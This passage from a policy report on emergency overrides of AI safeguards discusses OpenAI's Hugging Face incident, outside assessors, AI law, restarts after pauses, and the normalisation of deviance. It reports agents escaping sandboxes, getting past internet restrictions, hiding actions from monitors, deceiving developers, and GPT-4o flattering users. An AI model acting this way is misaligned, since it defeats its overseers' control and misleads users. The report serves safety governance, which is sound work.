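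The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is harder to fix. They say in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell how much the wording changed. When the investigators found the evidence incomplete, OpenAI did give them more time and data than it had first agreed to.

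To avoid relying entirely on OpenAI's selection of transcripts, the team also took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Any outside reviewer can use this method if two sets of records cover the same events. It can reveal missing agents but might not detect an altered transcript.

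After the incident, OpenAI took the safety precaution of deactivating and encrypting the research model that had driven most of the attack. The investigators therefore couldn't test how the model would behave in other circumstances, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. A company that isolates a dangerous system should preserve a secure way for reviewers to run such tests later.

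### OpenAI's own bodies and the November agreements

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on whether safeguards are adequate, could review overrides. It received the 17 recommendations that METR produced in 2025. The group has access and expertise, but executives make the decisions, so it would be a poor choice to review an executive's override.

The OpenAI nonprofit, which oversees the business, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, calls the Hugging Face incident the most significant test yet of the nonprofit's responsibility for safety. The power to halt a release would not have helped in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible. A board committee that reviews overrides also needs records from internal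 research. OpenAI also brought outside advisers into its own investigation, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

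Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. A further assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.
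- **Transluce**, a research lab that examines AI systems, will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training runs. They are the main audience for its findings, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

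Apollo's access covers "training intervention records", which sound similar to override records. OpenAI doesn't define the term in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, and it could mean emergency stops or routine changes that researchers make to a model's training. Apollo will use the records to test claims about the models, including the claim that training did not encourage them to subvert controls. It could do this without reviewing whether the person who intervened was right to, or should have done so sooner. As Mowshowitz notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

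Apollo's rule on interviews would also limit a review of human decisions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Reviewers can often confirm technical findings from logs, but a responder's reasons for letting a run continue may exist only in that person's memory, so publishing them would probably require the company's consent.

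NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

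OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, and the company has secrets to protect. But an employee who knows that a colleague ignored a warning is unlikely to report it through a channel that includes the employer.

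This problem got worse in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, staff need a written rule about what they may tell a reviewer, and a promise that the company won't punish them for following it.

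### Emergency departures in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation and nuclear regulators allow people to break safety rules in an emergency and attach a duty to report to the permission.

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command may depart from the general flight rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration requests one. Under 14 CFR 121.557, an airline's pilot in command must report such a deviation within ten days of returning to home base, even without a request.

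The limit on extent would be useful for AI systems. In the patching case, it would excuse only the first 90 minutes of the suspension. Reporting on request is less suitable, because no outsider would notice that a company had suspended a monitor. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, will often notice that an aircraft has left its assigned altitude, so the aviation regulator has a reasonable chance of knowing what to ask about.

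A nuclear reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which are binding limits on how staff may operate the reactor. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the licensee may depart from them in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the rules is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand.

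Under 10 CFR 50.72, the company must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical and within an hour. 10 CFR 50.73 also requires a written report within 60 days on the cause, the safety consequences and the corrective action. The departure itself triggers both reports, even if it worked perfectly.

An AI company could adopt most of this voluntarily. It would need a written list of limits, a trained person on every shift with authority to approve departures from them, and a fixed deadline for notifying someone outside the team. In the patching case, the incident lead's approval by phone at 02:08 already resembles the nuclear arrangement.

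The nuclear model only partly fits AI. A reactor operator knows which limits the regulator has approved, while companies choose most AI safeguards themselves and may change them every week. Operators also rarely depart from reactor limits under this rule, whereas people may overrule an AI code reviewer many times a day. A duty to notify within an hour would work only for a short list of serious safeguards, such as isolating agents in security tests or monitoring a model that can attack other systems.

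### What AI law requires

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require reports of harm or danger. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

| Provision | Applies from | Reporting duty | Could it cover a harmless override? |
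|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028, by type of system | None; it requires that people can override the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The same dates | Organisations that use high-risk systems report serious incidents and certain risks | Yes, if they stop the system because of such a risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents | No |
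| AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, the same dates as Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Only if a model's deception is itself reportable |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's, within 72 hours | As in California |

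None of these provisions specifically requires an organisation to report an emergency override when no harm followed, but Article 26 and the two state laws can indirectly bring such an override to an authority's attention.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring organisations to report an override. If an organisation has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority. A hospital that halts a diagnostic system because its advice looks dangerous would have to report the danger, even if no patient had been harmed. The duty doesn't cover a hospital that switches off a safeguard to keep the system running. Article 26 also requires users to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which gives reviewers some protection against losing evidence.

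California's SB 53 defines most critical safety incidents by injury, death or the occurrence of a catastrophic risk. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. If staff discovered such deception and halted the model before it did any damage, the company would have to report the deception, and the report would probably mention the halt. But if an executive suspended a monitor for a night and the model behaved well, the company would have nothing to report. The law does require large developers to give staff who manage these risks an anonymous internal channel for raising serious dangers, which could help an employee who witnesses such a suspension.

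New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, had a broader test. It covered any critical failure of technical or administrative controls that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This could have included a safeguard suspension that exposed a dangerous weakness, even if nobody was hurt. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's definition more closely.

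Even when harm follows, a reporting duty may not apply to the system that caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that duties under Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the research model that drove the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, so a regulator might argue that Article 55 covers some of the agents' activity. If it does, what OpenAI had to report would depend on which model each agent was using, even though it was a single attack.

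A company that wants an outside body to learn of harmless overrides therefore has to report them voluntarily, for instance through the near-miss sharing that US agencies proposed in October. It may also have to report an override under a contract, or under data-protection law if the override exposed someone's data.

### Litigation and candour

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that it tested its models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. The state is seeking court orders and civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

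According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number OpenAI itself had reported to the attorney general's office. Bonta then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Another company might conclude that it is safer not to count incidents, or to define them so narrowly that few events qualify. A reviewer who finds a missed override may also face pressure to leave it out, because a plaintiff would want to quote the same admission that other companies could learn from. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* has since reported an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape.

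Nobody has yet measured the suit's effect on candour, so that effect is still a prediction. Legal pressure can also produce evidence that a voluntary review would not. The Next Web reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Either step could secure the notes from 27 June, if any exist, whatever the company chooses to publish.

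A company can ask lawyers to direct a review so that legal privilege protects it in court, but a company that does this for every override may learn very little. Privilege generally covers communications with lawyers and leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. The company can also lose privilege by sharing the document, so it may withhold the findings from outside assessors and from other teams that could use them.

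Other industries protect candid reporting while keeping the facts available. In American medicine, a 2005 federal law shields certain safety analyses that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but patients' original records remain available to courts. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. US law also bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages, though courts can still hear evidence about the facts.

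Lawmakers could apply the same division to AI overrides. The override record, with its times, names, commands and stated reasons, would stay available to regulators, courts and people who suffered harm. Reviewers' discussion of what staff might have done better would get limited legal protection. The company would lose that protection if it destroyed records or invented an emergency. A company can't create this protection through a contract with its assessors, because a private agreement doesn't bind a court. Until lawmakers act, reviewers can keep the factual record separate from their evaluation and avoid promising staff confidentiality that a subpoena could break.

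## Restoring normal operation and making the changes

An emergency override ends when somebody decides to end it, and that decision can be wrong even if the override was right. In the patching case, the engineer had good reason to suspend the monitor at 02:10, but at 03:40 nobody decided whether to end the suspension. Organisations should treat restoration as a separate decision, with its own authority, checks and entry in the record.

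### Returning a suspended safeguard

Restoring a safeguard adds protection, so it should be easy. Anyone on duty should be able to do it, and the safeguard should return automatically when the override expires unless someone other than the person using the override approves an extension. In the patching case, the monitor was broken, so an automatic return would have left the agent unable to act until somebody repaired the monitor. That would have done little harm because the intruder was gone.

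Whoever confirms the return to normal operation should test the safeguard by sending it an action it ought to block. They should also check that it covers everything it covered before, since an engineer may have switched it off for several groups of servers and back on for only one. Finally, they should look for anything the suspension left behind, such as temporary passwords or tasks the agent has scheduled for later. A restored monitor checks only new actions, so somebody has to review the 12 changes the agent has already made and keep or reverse each one.

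### Restarting a stopped system

A restart removes the protection the stop provided, so the system should stay off until a named person approves the restart. That person should be responsible for the risk and not the schedule, because a manager whose project is late has a reason to accept weak evidence.

The approver needs to know what caused the problem and whether the repair works. They also need to know what the stop interrupted, because a half-finished payment or server update may go wrong when the system resumes. If an AI model learned the unwanted behaviour in training, repairing the network around it leaves that behaviour in place. A limited restart, with fewer users or permissions and a written condition for stopping again, can reveal problems these checks missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI paused the model for long tasks, then restored limited access with new monitoring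 that followed the direction of a whole session and could pause the session.

The approver should also ask whether the stop itself worked. On 22 February 1983, operators at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shut down a reactor by hand at almost the same moment as an automatic shutdown signal. The automatic shutdown had failed, but the manual one hid this, and the plant restarted. Three days later the automatic shutdown failed again, and operators took about 30 seconds to stop the reactor by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to have a procedure for analysing every unplanned shutdown and deciding whether a restart was safe. A person who halts an AI system by hand can hide the failure of an automatic stop in the same way.

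### Why one person should not certify the end

The engineer who overrode the system has a stake in how the override ends. Declaring the emergency over makes the override look brief and successful, while keeping a safeguard off can make the rest of the shift easier. The engineer may also be exhausted, and will tend to test the repair using the same understanding of the problem that guided the override, so the test will miss any error in that understanding.

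Factory safety rules appear to support the opposite approach. When US workers service a dangerous machine, each puts a personal lock on its power supply, and in general only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it, because nobody else can be sure that the worker is out of the machine. An engineer who stopped an AI system may likewise know of a danger that colleagues don't, so a restart should require the engineer's agreement if they can be reached, but that agreement shouldn't be enough on its own. A second person can repeat the key test and sign the record. If nobody else is awake, the safeguard can be restored at once and the second check done in the morning. A stopped system can usually stay off until then.

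### OpenAI's pause after 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model training on a search task got past the company's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff stopped it manually. OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other work in which those models used tools.

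The company also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. This went further than the response on 5 July, when staff rebuilt Artifactory and OpenAI described no change to the model.

#### The conditions for resuming

OpenAI set two conditions. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network filtering, and it had to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could pass or fail the first condition, but the second, as published, set no standard for the test results.

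The tests mattered more than the original repair, because if OpenAI had closed only the gap from 20 September, it would have restarted with many other ways out. OpenAI used teams of AI agents as the attackers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that weaknesses they found let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

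OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming on 1 October, and that it found no route agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that researchers gave the attacking agents code and hints, which made the test more demanding. It also notes that OpenAI itself judged the protections sufficient and accepts that future models may find other gaps.

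It is less clear whether OpenAI had repaired its means of stopping a run. The Tribune lists improvements to shutdown systems among the steps taken before the restart. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* connects Control Room with the failed automatic stop, but OpenAI didn't announce Control Room until November. Public accounts don't establish whether Control Room already covered these runs on 1 October. After Salem, a reviewer should want to know this first.

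#### How long it lasted and who decided

The reported 11 days began on 20 September, when staff stopped the single run, and ended on 1 October. The wider pause began later, on a date OpenAI hasn't given. Exame reports that OpenAI updated its incident report on 25 September. If the company didn't order the wider pause until that day, the pause lasted six days.

OpenAI hasn't named the person or body that approved the restart. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published seven weeks later, OpenAI writes that a model must pass a safety review to advance to its next stage. It adds that such decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. This doesn't commit OpenAI to involving either group, and it doesn't show whether either considered the October restart.

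OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have questioned it beforehand. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published a summary of their separate review of OpenAI's monitoring. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

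The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues more broadly that even if OpenAI follows its process for ending pauses perfectly, outsiders will learn nothing, because the company has never published the standard it applies. The objection fits the red-teaming condition well, because OpenAI could have published a pass mark, such as no attacking agent reaching the internet in a stated number of attempts, without revealing any weakness.

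#### The earlier pause and Anthropic's

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the earlier one, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each type of work separately, moving safety research to the new environments first. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published the post on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

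Resuming one piece of work at a time limits the damage a mistaken restart can do, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. The failure of 20 September happened about a month after that post, despite the hardening and red-teaming the post described. OpenAI called the September incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which is some evidence that the new controls helped.

Anthropic's pause that summer was more selective. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, the company reported that it had halted external cyber-security evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It resumed only part of this work. Pausing by type of work is less disruptive than pausing every use of the most capable models, but it relies on staff to recognise which work is dangerous. The September incident at OpenAI, for example, arose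 in a search task, which looks less risky than a hacking test. Anthropic continued to add limits after August. In October, InfoCom reported that the company had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban on live access during training.

### Turning a finding into a change

Once normal operation is back, the organisation has to decide what to do about the conditions that made the override necessary. Reviewers can choose between the four main options by asking the following questions in order.

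| Question | If yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the safeguard broken, or did it block something it was designed to allow? | Repair the safeguard | A standby monitor takes over when the main one fails |
| Did the safeguard work, but approval take too long to get? | Repair the normal route | One approval covers several hundred identical restarts |
| Would reviewers allow the forbidden action on an ordinary day? | Widen the ordinary rule | The agent may restart a single server without asking |
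| Did the override free more than the emergency needed, or last longer? | Narrow the emergency route | The switch frees the agent only on named servers, for 90 minutes |

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. In the patching case, the monitor was broken, so the company should repair it and add a standby. The override also covered every server and ran over by more than five hours, so the company should narrow the emergency route as well. It shouldn't widen the ordinary rule, because nobody would want the agent to work unmonitored in normal conditions. A wider rule would apply every day, so it needs better evidence than one emergency. Repeated overrides of the same kind can provide that evidence.

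Reviewers can then test a proposed change on paper by working through the same night as if the change had been in place. A standby monitor would have made the override unnecessary, and an automatic cut-off at 03:40 would have prevented the agent from making the 12 unrelated changes. Reviewers should also test the change against a justified override, to see whether it would have interfered with necessary work. A 90-minute cut-off would fail this test if patching took two hours and nobody could extend the limit.

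After a missed override, the organisation should usually make the emergency route easier to use, not narrow it. It has to do this if responders didn't know who could stop a system or had no tool for doing it.

Each change needs an owner, a deadline and a test. To test the cut-off, the owner could suspend the monitor during a drill and check whether it comes back on by itself.

### Why retraining and reminders are weak remedies

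In the patching case, an automatic cut-off would work whether or not anyone remembered to restore the safeguards. Reminding engineers to restore them promptly would be the easiest response, but the engineer almost certainly knew to do that already. A reminder also reaches only the people who work there now, and one of them would have to remember it months later at the end of an exhausting night.

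Hospitals use formal inquiries called root-cause analyses to find out why a serious incident happened. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks the resulting actions by how likely they are to work. It rates training, warnings and new policies as weak, and checklists and better software as intermediate. The strongest actions change equipment or surroundings to make the mistake difficult or impossible.

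Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 analyses from one academic medical centre over eight years. Teams proposed 731 solutions across 106 of these analyses. Training was the most common type, at 20 per cent, followed by process changes at 19.6 per cent and reinforcement of existing policy at 15.2 per cent. Several types of incident happened again during the period despite repeated analyses.

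*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in Victoria, Australia. The study applied the Veterans Affairs ranking to 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses. Only 8 per cent of the recommendations were strong and 48 per cent were weak, and 72 per cent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis and found only two that showed, to some extent, that it had made patients safer.

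These studies show that hospitals often choose weak remedies, but they are less direct evidence that the weak remedies caused the repeat incidents, because none of them randomly assigned some hospitals to retrain staff and others to change equipment. The ranking of remedies is based largely on engineering experience. Liberati and colleagues (2018) used a similar ranking from industry to classify 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four English hospitals had planned, and 35 fell into one of its weakest categories. They questioned whether such a ranking suits healthcare, where much of the work depends on people coordinating with one another.

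The basic argument still holds for AI overrides, probably more strongly than in a hospital, because software can easily enforce a time limit or a narrower permission. Training is still necessary when an organisation introduces a new stop tool, but it is a poor remedy when the person already knew the rule.

OpenAI's repair after 20 September was strong by the hospital ranking. Business Standard reports that the company added blocking controls at two independent layers, and that either one would have prevented the access. Strong remedies can be burdensome, however. Before OpenAI announced its ban on live internet access, Steven Adler, a former researcher there, had warned that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. InfoCom reports that he also doubted whether the safety gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI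 chose a less burdensome option, training its models on stored copies of web pages while the infrastructure keeps the outside connections it needs to run.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Two cases from 2025 are old enough to show whether a review led to lasting change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback counts as a stop, and few people have disputed that it was justified.

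OpenAI then published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an account of the release decision. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a comparison test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and so no figures to support the testers' concern. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

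OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the figures looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to measure flattery, and when it released GPT-5 that August, it reported a flattery score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they show that it kept testing for flattery after the news coverage ended.

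The promise to block releases is harder for outsiders to assess, because companies rarely announce the models they hold back. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, and the company withheld it partly for dishonesty, as the 2025 promise called for. By then, though, the break-in at Hugging Face had given the company a stronger reason for caution.

The change doesn't seem to have reached the rest of the company. In May 2026, an internal team noticed the agents' message board, but work continued, as it had after the GPT-4o testers' warning. OpenAI's 2025 change applied to decisions about releasing a model, and nobody was planning to release this one. If reviewers had asked where else in the company people could discount a tester's warning, OpenAI might have made a broader change.

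### xAI's changes to Grok's prompt

xAI said that the change that had Grok bringing up South Africa in May 2025 was unauthorised, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of changes to the system prompt. There was no emergency. The change was therefore a bypass of a safeguard but not an emergency override, and a stricter emergency procedure would have done nothing to prevent it.

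A similar case had occurred in February, when xAI blamed an employee for adding an instruction without approval. The instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't alter them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The checks were potentially a strong remedy because software can block unreviewed changes.

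On 8 July, the bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update to code that fed into the bot. The update had brought back old instructions, including ones telling the bot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. It was live for 16 hours before xAI dealt with it.

xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the July update, so it isn't certain that the new checks failed. They may have covered direct edits to the prompt but not a code change that altered the prompt indirectly. In that case, the company had protected the route someone used in May and left another one open. The 16 hours are stronger evidence against the monitoring team, which xAI had promised precisely to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. Either the team wasn't yet working or it responded far too slowly.

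After the July failure, xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system. A reviewer could test that repair by trying to make unapproved changes to Grok's instructions through every route that affects them, including routes nobody has used yet.

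## How emergency use becomes routine

If an organisation repairs nothing after an emergency override, the safeguard still gets in the way, and people now know that the bypass works. They are likely to use it again, for weaker reasons each time, until it becomes part of ordinary work. This can happen without anyone deciding that the safeguard no longer matters.

### From one emergency to a habit

Suppose the company in the patching case holds no review. The team first suspended the monitor in a real emergency, and doing so worked quickly. The team correctly concludes that the bypass works, but it also comes to believe that the agent is safe without the monitor, and one night is very little evidence for that.

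A month later the monitor is running but slow, and a fault takes the company's online shop down. Waiting for the monitor's approvals would keep the shop closed for another 40 minutes. Customers are waiting and the last suspension broke nothing, so the engineer on call suspends the monitor. The situation is urgent, but waiting would lose the company some sales, whereas waiting in the first case could have let an intruder take over the network. The next suspension happens because a software release is late.

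Colleagues then copy the practice. A new engineer finds the command for suspending the monitor in the team's handover notes, without the conditions that justified it. Imitating experienced colleagues is usually a good way to learn a job, and a newcomer who insisted on waiting for the monitor would seem to be criticising everyone else.

Before long the company's plans depend on the bypass. A manager sees that monthly patching takes two hours and books a two-hour window for it, without knowing that it would take five with the monitor on. From then on, an engineer who leaves the monitor running will miss the deadline and have to explain why.

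Meanwhile nobody repairs the monitor. Engineers complained in the spring that it was slow, but most now bypass it instead of waiting, so the complaints have stopped and the people who schedule repairs have put other work first. By this stage the company can't simply forbid suspensions, because its patching schedule would collapse without them.

Later suspensions could lose the company money on average without the team seeing anything wrong. On the earlier figures, the first suspension carried a 2 per cent chance of serious damage, an expected loss of 20,000 pounds, which the emergency justified. Suppose each later one carries the same risk but saves only 5,000 pounds of work. The company then loses an average of 15,000 pounds each time, but in 98 cases out of 100 the engineer sees only a saving. After 50 such suspensions, there is still a 36 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong. A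 team with that record would have saved 250,000 pounds and would find it hard to believe that the suspensions had not been worth the risk.

People tend to overestimate what a clean record proves. After 20 harmless suspensions, the risk of harm each time could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show from experience alone that the risk is below one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 harmless suspensions. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout, but companies often change the model behind an agent within months.

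### Vaughan, Snook and Rasmussen

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, because hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The designers had expected no gas to reach the rings, but engineers found damage to one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seal had enough safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. When they found damage again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

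Vaughan found this sequence repeated over several years: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review, a decision to accept the risk, and another launch. The night before the disaster, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had reversed by then. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but now those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe.

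Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe, contrary to a popular explanation of the disaster that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Her account warns against relying on correct paperwork, because an organisation could record, approve and review every suspension of a monitor and still come to accept a level of risk that it would have refused at the start.

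Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied a different disaster in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Planners write rules for the worst case, when units depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly interact, so each adapts the rules to its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely entered the no-fly zone before fighters had checked it, which the written orders prohibited. Such habits caused no trouble until the units had to interact and each assumed the others were following the written rules.

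Snook adds the danger of several teams drifting separately. The engineers in the patching case might suspend the monitor because they trust the network filter to contain the agent. The network team might have relaxed the filter because it trusts the monitor to catch anything unusual. Each decision could be reasonable if the other safeguard were working, so a reviewer who examined one team at a time might approve both.

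In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model, in which people work within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push people away from the financial boundary, and people look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. Losses show up in the accounts and tired staff notice overwork, but the safety boundary is hard to see. This is especially true in a system with several layers of protection, because when one layer fails, the others usually still hold.

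This model explains why drift can speed up even when nobody's attitude has changed. If the company in the patching case doubled its servers and hired no one, engineers would suspend the monitor more often. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter the drift, but only while the organisation kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to cope near it. His model is a way of thinking about accidents, but it doesn't predict when one will occur.

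All three accounts draw heavily on disasters, so they can't show how often drift ends harmlessly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own cases, which include Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Exception access in Norwegian hospitals

Evidence from places where no disaster had occurred is therefore useful. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Role-based rules determined which records staff could normally open, but an exception mechanism let them open others if they gave a reason. The study found that staff used the mechanism too often and too widely for it to count as an exception.

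They also found that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were preset options or uninformative. When override use becomes routine, the organisation still collects the evidence but can no longer learn much from it, and staff who know that nobody will read their reasons have little incentive to write good ones.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded shares for what appears to be the same Norwegian study. About half of 100,000 patient records had been opened through the exception route, and about 45 per cent of users had used it. Those figures can't show how many openings were improper. Many were probably part of ordinary care, and Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons were a good starting point for working out what the normal rules should have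 allowed.

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that the rules fitted badly because care is unpredictable, and clinicians sometimes need a record in situations the rule-writers did not anticipate. The thesis recommends fitting access to the process of care, so that a clinician who becomes involved with a patient gets the record through the normal route.

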